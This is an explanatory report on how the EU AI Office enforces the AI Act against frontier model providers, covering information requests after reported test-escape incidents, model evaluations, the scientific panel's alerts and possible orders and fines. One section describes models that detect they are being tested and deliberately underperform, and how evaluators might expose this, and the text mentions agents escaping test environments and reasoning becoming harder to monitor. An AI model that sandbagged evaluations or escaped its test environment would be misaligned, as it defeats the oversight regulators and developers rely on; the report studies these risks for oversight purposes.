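The Commission had considered formal questions about the summer's incidents before it had the power to send them. On 31 July, two days before that power took effect, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic would provide more information. "We will see also if we need to follow up more formally," one official added, according to a news story carried by Euronext.

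The Commission followed up in October by asking both companies for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which cites Bloomberg. In November, according to Uuk's summary, a Commission spokesperson said it had asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The spokesperson was probably describing the October questions, but could have meant a later letter.

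The question about where the EU was affected matters because of the exemption for research and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the dispute over this exemption, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Under that theory, the Commission needs evidence of effects in the EU. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident had affected customers there.

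Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests. He may well be right about an incident that involves only an unreleased model, but his argument is stronger against a fine than against a request for information. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and the Commission can ask how they assess the risks of those models and keep them secure. To find out whether the exemption applies, it also needs facts from the companies, such as which models were involved and whether they were already on the market. Both companies replied, so no court has had to decide whether they could have refused.

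The question about changed practices could also help the Commission examine companies' earlier risk assessments. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company now says it has added a barrier between its test environment and the internet, the AI Office can ask why its earlier risk assessment had not called for one. This is a little unfair on companies that learn from their mistakes, and a cautious lawyer might advise describing such changes as briefly as possible, though the penalty for incomplete answers should discourage that.

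Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If that reasoning becomes harder to follow, a company could miss the next incident. Signatories must already report such a change in their Model Reports, so the AI Office can compare a company's reply with what it filed. The question also matches a concern of the scientific panel, which met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor models, according to the European Commission.

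Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient before it sent its requests. Neither account gives the Office's reasons. The later questions suggest that the documents did not give a full count of incidents, a clear account of the effects in the EU or enough detail on what the companies had changed. Each company chose what to hand over and may have written mainly about the incidents already in the news. The AI Office may also have had some of these facts already and wanted them in a form that would expose the companies to a fine if they were wrong.

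The timing of that judgement is unclear too. Euronews published its report on 14 October, the day Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin about the requests. She listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects raised in August. The AI Office may therefore have found the voluntary documents insufficient as early as August, and asked about individual incidents only later.

By early December both companies had replied to the Commission. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not said whether the answers are complete, although Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings in December or January.

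## Model evaluations and the capacity to carry them out

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office examine a model directly instead of relying on what the provider writes about it. The Office had probably not used this power by early December 2026, when the Commission said it had sent only requests for information. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so it could have begun one quietly, but there is no public sign that it did.

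### Two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92, in the European Commission's online edition, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The Office may assess whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

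The AI Office must request information before it can evaluate a model to check compliance, but it can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without an earlier request or any suspicion that the provider has broken a rule. Christoph describes systemic-risk evaluations as if they depended on an alert, but the words "in particular" suggest that an alert is only the most typical reason for one. If several hospitals reported attacks that seemed to involve the same model, the AI Office could evaluate it without requesting information first or waiting for an alert.

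In either case it must first consult the AI Board. The member states on the Board cannot veto an evaluation, but they could slow one down. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. An urgent evaluation could hardly wait that long, but Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so an exchange of letters would presumably be enough.

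Before asking for access, the AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. The request for access must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access, so a company has less excuse for ignoring it than for ignoring a request for information.

Under the Commission's procedural rules, a request for access takes the form of a decision, which the provider can challenge in the EU's courts. A challenge does not suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension, so the provider would normally have to give access to its model while the case was pending.

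### What access can include

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code. The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 are much more specific. They allow the Commission to ask for:

- access through a programming interface, where evaluators send the model inputs and receive its outputs
- internal access, up to and beyond what the provider's own employees have
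- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running

Access to the model must suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the AI Office only wants to know whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, it doesn't need the model's weights. But the provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection.

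The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the AI Office's test questions could train its next model to pass them. The limit to what is necessary matters because companies also use logs to detect intruders, and evaluators doing unlogged work on an unfiltered model would be an attractive target for a thief.

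On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) welcomed the Commission's initiative in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

For some models, the AI Office does not need to request access. It can use any public chatbot as a customer, although it would then see only the version with safeguards on. It can also download models whose developers publish the weights, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory, so the AI Office would still need a lot of hardware to run the model.

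### Checking one claim from a Model Report

Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier, reports that its model solved 3 of 40 cyberattack tasks, or 7.5%. Larch's second cyber tier, which requires much stricter safeguards, begins at 20%. The AI Office can use the documents to check that the percentage is right, the sample outputs look genuine and the conclusion follows from the result, but they don't show whether anyone else would get the same score.

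| What the evaluators want to know | What they do | What access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the figure is right | Run the same 40 tasks again on the same version | A programming interface with the filters off |
| Whether Larch tried hard enough | Allow more attempts, add better tools, retrain the model on similar tasks | High capacity, plus the weights or another way to retrain |
| Whether the model held back | Disguise the tasks as ordinary work and examine the model's internal state | The ability to inspect and change that state |
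| Whether customers get the model Larch tested | Compare the tested version with the one in use | The hosting infrastructure |

The filters have to be off so that evaluators can measure the model's capabilities separately from the filters' effect. If the model refused all 40 tasks with the filters on, that would be good evidence that Larch's filters work, but evaluators still wouldn't know what a thief could do with the weights.

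The number of attempts can matter just as much. If the model solves a task in 5% of attempts and Larch let it try only once, it almost certainly failed. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92).

Fifty attempts at each of the 40 tasks make 2,000 runs. If each run takes two hours and Larch allows the evaluators only five at a time, they will need 800 hours, or more than a month. With 100 at a time, they will need 40 hours. A provider could therefore obstruct an evaluation without refusing access, by limiting how many runs can happen at once. This is presumably why the rules let the Commission specify capacity.

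Suppose the evaluators find that the model can solve 12 of the 40 tasks, or 30%, if it gets 50 attempts at each. Larch might reply that its tier counts only first attempts. Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but leaves the AI Office enforcing against definitions it has little power over, and Larch's reply would be an example. But the Code required Larch's testers to match the effort that realistic attackers could make, and a realistic attacker would try more than once, so the AI Office would have a decent answer.

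Access to the model is less useful for checking claims about how a company built it. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the three groups behind the November open letter, want the EU to verify claims about computation too. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). A company that trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens would have used about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold for a systemic-risk model. With 10 trillion tokens, the figure would be 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. The AI Office could confirm the number of parameters from the weights, but not the number of tokens. For that, it would need training records, which it could demand under Article 91.

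### Models that behave differently under test

Even an honest company can report a misleading result if its model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The model might act more cautiously than with real users, or deliberately solve fewer tasks than it could. Repeating the company's test would then produce the same misleading result.

One way to check whether a model is holding back is to give it the same tasks in two settings, one that is obviously a test and another that looks like ordinary work. Suppose Larch's model solves 3 of 40 tasks in the first setting and 9 of 40 in the second. If the setting made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in nine. The evaluators would need more tasks or repeated runs before concluding that the model was holding back, and they would have to check that the realistic versions were not just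 easier.

With deeper access, evaluators could also look for patterns of internal activity that appear when the model detects a test. If they suppress such a pattern and the score rises, the model was probably performing below its ability. If the score stays the same, they learn less, because they may have suppressed the wrong pattern. They can't do any of this through an ordinary programming interface, so the Commission's right to inspect and change a model's state matters in practice.

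The AI Office would have an advantage over the company in such tests if it wrote its own questions and kept them secret, because the model could not have learned them in training.

### Models that never leave the company

"Internal access" in the procedural rules describes how deeply evaluators may look into a model. It does not give the AI Office a right to examine every model a company has. The Act exempts research before release, so a company could contest a request for access to a model it had never released, unless that model was a further-trained version of a released one or was already in commercial use.

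This is a serious limit if a company's most capable models are unreleased. The AI Office is now looking at a method that might overcome it. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". In this approach, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The call lists internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records as examples of what they might see.

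An embedded evaluator would help most before a release. In the earlier example, Larch's engineers might have started using the new model in April, but the AI Office would not have received most of the evidence about it until late June. An evaluator could have watched the tests in between, including any that Larch stopped early or left out of its report.

The workshop will discuss how long such evaluators should stay, what they may publish and when a company may redact their findings. It may also cover cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. Rotation seems wise because people who spend a year in a company's offices may start to see its staff as colleagues or hope for a job there.

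So far this is a consultation, and companies have no duty to accept embedded evaluators. The Commission could use Article 92 to demand employee-level access to a model that the Act covers, but a permanent presence inside a company would be hard to justify under a provision about evaluating "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

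### Mythos: access without the power to demand it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, European authorities had very little insight into the model, and only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test it directly.

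The AI Office could ask for access but had no power to demand it until August. According to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Sioli also said that her office's analysis showed the model had significant capabilities. Since the office could not test the model, that analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic and others had said about it.

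OpenAI then announced on 11 May that it planned to give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and to a cybersecurity version, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*). George Osborne, who led the talks for OpenAI, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety" (The Parliament Magazine, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). OpenAI probably had a commercial motive too, since it was contacting member states about the same model and the offer made a competitor look uncooperative.

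Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier made that comparison openly. He said one company was "proactively offering" access, while four or five meetings with the other had not reached the stage where he could speculate about access. He didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether the Commission had actually requested access to Mythos, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused a clear request or the Commission had never made one.

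About three weeks later, Anthropic offered access to Mythos to a different body, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. It was reasonable to settle this first, since anyone who broke into ENISA's systems might also have been able to use Mythos.

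In mid-June the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

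Euronews (2026) reported six days later that the US had lifted the controls and that ENISA had gained restricted access. The report of access was probably either premature or a reference to ENISA's place in the programme rather than actual use. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA did not have access to the latest version, 5.1.

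ENISA's access doesn't necessarily help the AI Office. ENISA wants to know how a model like Mythos could affect Europe's cyber defences, whereas the AI Office has to judge whether Anthropic properly assessed and limited the model's risks. The Next Web reported in late July that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

Regnier said in May that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once its enforcement powers began. Article 92 puts the Commission in a much stronger position to get access, but might not have guaranteed it, because Anthropic could have argued that a preview for selected partners was not yet on the EU market. That argument would fail if any partner received the model in the EU in the course of business, since a model can be on the market under the Act without being released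 to the general public.

The American ban would have been a harder problem because EU law can penalise a company for withholding a model but cannot make the US government permit the model's export. Anthropic could not have obeyed both the US government and the Commission, and the Commission would have had difficulty fining it for negligence when the US government had forbidden it to comply.

### Who would do the testing

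The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may choose members of the scientific panel directly, select people from a standing list it draws up after an open call, or hire them through public procurement. All of these experts must commit to keeping the provider's secrets and maintaining proper security.

Experts must be independent of every provider, including those they are not examining. In judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. These criteria are hard to meet in a small field where much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working for the companies or under contract to them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified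 independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. However, the Commission only has to consider past contracts, which do not automatically disqualify an expert.

A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The AI Office has done more visible work on the evaluators whom providers hire. It is developing a system to score them on qualifications and independence, and experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal at a workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission. The scores could help it decide how far to trust an outside report attached to a Model Report, and so whether it needs to test the model again. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop states that the requirements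 would not apply to experts appointed under Article 92. It also mentions a Network of Evaluators, formed from participants in two earlier workshops, which the AI Office could presumably draw on when it looks for candidates.

More testing capacity should come in 2027. In its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission promised a call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity" that would support the AI Office by strengthening outside assessment of models. The Commission also promised to write a blueprint with ENISA for access to advanced models for cybersecurity purposes. The blueprint is guidance for organisations that want to use these models for their own cyber defence, so it would not replace an access decision under Article 92.

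### Staff and the critics

Virkkunen told the Polish MEP Piotr Müller that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff. The two figures probably describe the same unit, and the difference could come from departures, unfilled posts or a different way of counting.

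McNeil (2026) gives a third figure in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reporting on 31 July that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were new and joined the safety unit, the unit would have grown to between 74 and about 80 people. But McNeil does not say which unit they were joining, and 38 is close enough to 36 that the report may have described the existing team as an addition.

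The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though the real gap is a little smaller because supervising these models also includes work on copyright and transparency. Pour Demain also found the projected budget inadequate.

If ten companies have systemic-risk models, a unit of 40 has about four people for each company. They would have to read the company's Framework, Model Reports and incident reports, follow up on them, and handle any other incoming work. They could design an evaluation and judge its results, but outside experts would probably have to do much of the testing.

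More money for posts would not automatically fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written before the enforcement powers began, reported advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The AI Office had still hired people from Google, Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, but at that point it had not found a head for the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, whose job would include evaluating general-purpose models.

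Members of the European Parliament from several political groups have pressed the Commission on the AI Office's resources. Five of them, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, wrote on 18 May that these did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". The think tank CEPS (2026) focuses on skills and independence. It wants the AI Office to be able to test models for offensive cyber capabilities itself rather than rely on developers' attestations. It cites the weeks that ENISA spent asking for access to Mythos as a warning.

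Virkkunen's reply to Müller partly answers these critics. She pointed out that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, that ENISA provides support, and that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. Those are good reasons to think that the AI Office could evaluate one model on one risk. They are weaker reasons to think that it could run several evaluations at once or evaluate biological risks, where a background in cybersecurity is of limited use. Until the new evaluation capacity is running, the AI Office would have to find panel members and other outside experts without close ties to the companies to cover such gaps.

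## Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel's experts may test models for the AI Office and can also warn it about a model on their own initiative. After a qualified alert under Article 90 of the AI Act, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to investigate or take other measures. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued one.

### Who sits on the panel

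The panel's legal basis is Article 68 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*. Besides alerts, the article tasks the panel with helping to develop methods for testing models, advising on which ones count as systemic-risk models and supporting national authorities that ask for help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

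The regulation allows up to 60 members, and the Commission chose the maximum. According to the Future of Life Institute, it took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed the experts on 1 June 2026, two months before Article 90 took effect. They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. This limits how many specialists the European Commission can appoint from the United States and Britain, where many experts in frontier AI are based. On the Commission's list, 11 of the 60 members come from outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, one fewer than the rules allow. The 11 include two Americans, two Britons and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

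During their term, members may not work for any provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of their interests and any relevant interests of close family members. Former employees of providers can serve. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Allowing this seems sensible, because people who have worked at a frontier company have a better idea of what its documents might leave out.

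The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and the Commission cannot veto an alert. But the Commission selects the members, and the AI Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Members receive pay only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they are unpaid when they prepare an alert on their own initiative.

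The members recommend a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

### From suspicion to decision

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a systemic-risk model.

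The panel needs only to suspect a risk, and does not have to show that harm is likely or that the provider has broken a rule. But the risk must be "concrete", which excludes a general worry about where AI is heading. It must also exist at EU level, which presumably excludes a risk confined to one company's customers in one city.

The second ground concerns classification. A company might have trained a model past the computation threshold without notifying the Commission, or a smaller model might be as capable as the largest ones. An alert can lead the Commission to designate such a model as posing systemic risk.

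The alert must describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and identify the provider's point of contact. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. It does not have to supply test results or propose a remedy.

At least a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of the 60, must approve the alert. Because the majority is of all members, not responding has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure could change this, since they may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. The regulation does not specify whether the panel may use this procedure to approve alerts.

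The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which it can also use to correct or withdraw the alert later. The AI Office then has two weeks from receipt of a complete alert to decide whether to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it asks for more information before deciding, the alert does not count as complete until the panel replies, so a single question could delay the deadline considerably.

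If the AI Office decides not to take measures, it must close the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons for refusing to request information for the panel, but not for closing an alert.

The Commission must consider an alert, but it does not have to act on it. Article 90 says only that the Commission "may exercise the powers" in that part of the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 163* refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which sounds more automatic, but a recital cannot make the use of an optional power mandatory.

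The AI Office must inform the AI Board before launching a measure and consult the Board before an evaluation. If the Office closes the alert, no rule requires it to tell the Board, so national governments might never learn that most of the panel had suspected a model of being dangerous.

The AI Office can respond to an alert by demanding information or evaluating the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. If the AI Office launches a measure, the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on it: a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors.

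An alert adds little to the AI Office's legal powers, because the office can already request information about a systemic-risk model or evaluate it without one. An alert does add a deadline, and it puts pressure on the office because a majority of the experts chosen by the Commission have formally supported it.

### What members can see

The rules give panel members no right to read the Model Reports and incident reports that companies send to the AI Office. The AI Office could presumably show these reports to members working on a particular task, since all members have signed confidentiality declarations. The Commission has not disclosed whether any member has seen the reports.

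The panel's formal way to get confidential information is to ask the Commission, under Article 91(3), to request it from a provider. A third of the members must back the request, and the rapporteur must show that the panel could not do its task without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. That is difficult for someone who has never seen the company's records.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request, and the provider then needs time to answer. The AI Office can refuse to share the answer with the rapporteur if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

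Only an appointed rapporteur can request evidence, and the Commission or the secretariat, not the panel, appoints rapporteurs. Members who want to prepare an alert on their own initiative would therefore need the cooperation of the body they want to alert before they could ask it for evidence.

If the AI Office grants access, only the rapporteur and the contributors, usually two, may read the documents, and only for a limited time. If these three people read the Model Report of Larch, the invented company from earlier, and concluded that criminals could use its model against hospitals, at least 28 colleagues would have to vote for the alert without seeing the evidence. The three could share their conclusion, but probably not the confidential details behind it.

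Without such access, the panel has to base an alert on public sources, which often lack the information needed to describe a concrete risk. Public summaries can omit test results, and outside researchers cannot see whether a company has already fixed a flaw they found or how often people have tried to misuse its commercial model.

In the RubyGems incident, the researchers' allegations might have given the panel "reason to suspect" a risk, but the panel could not have checked them against OpenAI's internal records. An alert would also have given the AI Office little information beyond what the researchers had already published.

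The panel can gather some evidence itself. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders, such as security researchers or companies. But the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a witness might be reluctant to describe a trade secret or a working method of attack. Members can also test models whose weights anyone can download, and the panel's expertise includes evaluating capabilities and measuring training computation. Writing an alert is therefore easiest for open models and hardest for those a company keeps in-house.

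### Both grounds in one case

Suppose that in autumn 2027 another invented company, Tern, publishes the weights of a new model without having notified the Commission. Tern states that the model has 150 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold for a systemic-risk model. Several panel members download the model and find that it can break into remote-access software used by hospitals in nine member states.

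| | Concrete risk | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| What the members suspect | Criminals could use the model to disrupt hospitals in several countries | Training took more than 10^25 operations |
| Their evidence | Their own tests of the downloaded model | Tern's published figures |
| What they cannot find out | Whether Tern knew of the danger before release | Whether the figures are exact |
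| What the AI Office could do | Evaluate the model | Demand the training records |

The calculation depends heavily on Tern's figures. If Tern had rounded up from 11 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 9.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The members could still send the alert because they need only a reason to suspect that the model qualifies. Their test results would also help, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

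The members would be wise to cite both grounds. Article 92 allows the AI Office to investigate systemic risks only in systemic-risk models. If the alert mentioned only the hospitals, Tern could argue that its model was not a systemic-risk model and that the AI Office had no basis for such an investigation.

The alert passes with 33 members in favour, 6 against and 21 not replying. It would have failed with 30 in favour, even if nobody had opposed it. The panel sends the alert on Monday 8 November, which gives the AI Office until 22 November to decide. On 18 November the AI Office asks for the logs of the members' tests. The logs arrive on 29 November, so the new deadline is 13 December. The model can still be downloaded during the five weeks between the alert and the new deadline.

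### What the panel has done so far

The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work do not mention an alert. The most detailed account, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, covers the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November 2026. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and on where it needed scientific advice. The members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on four areas of risk: cyberattacks, manipulation and related social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

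The panel has already had some influence on enforcement. The agenda of its special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October included the recent loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Virkkunen said the panel's recommendations would also inform the guidance companies receive on evaluating their models and how much time to allow for it, according to a Reuters story published by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh told the AI Board about the panel's work in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

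The panel could have issued an alert without the public knowing. The regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish includes the panel's opinions and recommendations, but not its alerts. An alert might count as a kind of opinion, but the secretariat does not have to publish opinions that would disclose trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests, and an alert about a dangerous model might well do that.

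More likely, the panel has not issued an alert. Article 90 had applied for only four months by early December, and the panel was still working out its priorities in late November. The AI Office also already knew about the most obvious candidates for an alert. It was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents before Article 90 took effect, so an alert would mostly have covered incidents it was already looking into. Suggesting questions was also quicker and, as far as is known, did not require the 31 votes that an alert does.

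The Commission describes the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as the AI Office's own, and there is no sign that the panel formally asked for them under Article 91(3). If it did not, the panel members who helped write the questions have no right to see the answers.

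## Required measures and fines

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to fix a problem or take a model off the market, and Article 101 lets it fine the provider. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced any order or fine against a model provider, but it had warned that it could recall models and was reportedly preparing its first two formal cases.

### Orders to a provider

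Under Article 93, in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission may request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

These requests are orders in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

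The Commission can order providers to comply with Article 53, which covers documentation, copyright and the summary of training content, and Article 54, which requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative. This power does not extend to Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can therefore order a company to appoint a representative, but not to test a model properly or report an incident. The drafters may have assumed that orders to reduce a risk would be enough to enforce Article 55. But such an order cannot be used to obtain a missing incident report, and it requires an evaluation first.

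The Commission can still fine a breach of Article 55, and it can use a request for information to get the facts of an unreported incident. Under Annex XI, the documentation required by Article 53 must describe how the provider evaluated a systemic-risk model and what it found, so the Commission could obtain missing test results by ordering the provider to comply with Article 53. It is harder for the Commission to make a provider improve weak safeguards.

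The AI Office has to evaluate a model before the Commission can order the company to reduce the model's systemic risk. As Article 93 is worded, a serious incident, an alert from the scientific panel or an admission in a company's reply is not enough. There is no public sign that the AI Office has evaluated a model, so the Commission probably could not yet order OpenAI or Anthropic to isolate their tests better.

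Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission withdraw a model from the market without an evaluation, but would require one before the Commission could order even a small fix. A court would probably reject a withdrawal if a small fix would have worked, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Withdrawal without an evaluation would be easier to defend if the provider had refused to give evaluators access to the model.

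The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching more customers, while recall takes it back from existing customers or disables it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do either by switching off access in the EU. Tern, the invented company that published its model's weights, could take down the download page but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. A restriction could be much milder, such as an order to Larch, the other invented company, to switch off its web-browsing tool in the EU. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers a recall unlikely but advises businesses to design their products so that they can switch models easily.

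### Urgent cases

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance regulation. The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before ordering a measure, but can skip this step in an emergency.

The European Commission's procedural rules also let it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this without an evaluation if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds prima facie (at first sight of the evidence) that the provider has broken the Act.

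This route has two weak points. First, the Act does not mention interim measures against model providers and authorises the Commission only to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, so a provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. Second, Article 101 does not list ignoring an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to base the fine on the original breach instead.

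### Ending a case with commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it orders a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers measures against a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

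Suppose the AI Office suspects that Larch tests its models in an environment they could escape. Larch might offer to cut all internet connections during cyberattack tests, have an outside firm check the isolation, and send the AI Office the results every three months. The Commission could make these commitments binding without evaluating the model, because Article 93 requires an evaluation only for an order to reduce a risk. Commitments are therefore the Commission's easiest way to get better safeguards.

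Commitments that a company offers under the AI Act are harder to enforce than binding commitments in competition law, where the Commission can fine a company simply for breaking them. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", but a company offers commitments itself, so it could argue that nobody requested them. The procedural rules let the Commission reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments, if the decision to close the case relied on incorrect information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The Commission would then have to prove the original breach, perhaps years later.

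Christoph argues that meaningful commitments would show that the system can produce results without years of litigation, and that other providers would conclude from vague assurances that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. The AI Office could also verify specific promises, such as Larch's quarterly checks. But a case that ends in commitments leaves disputed points of law unresolved.

### The size of a fine

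Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the relevant provisions of the Act
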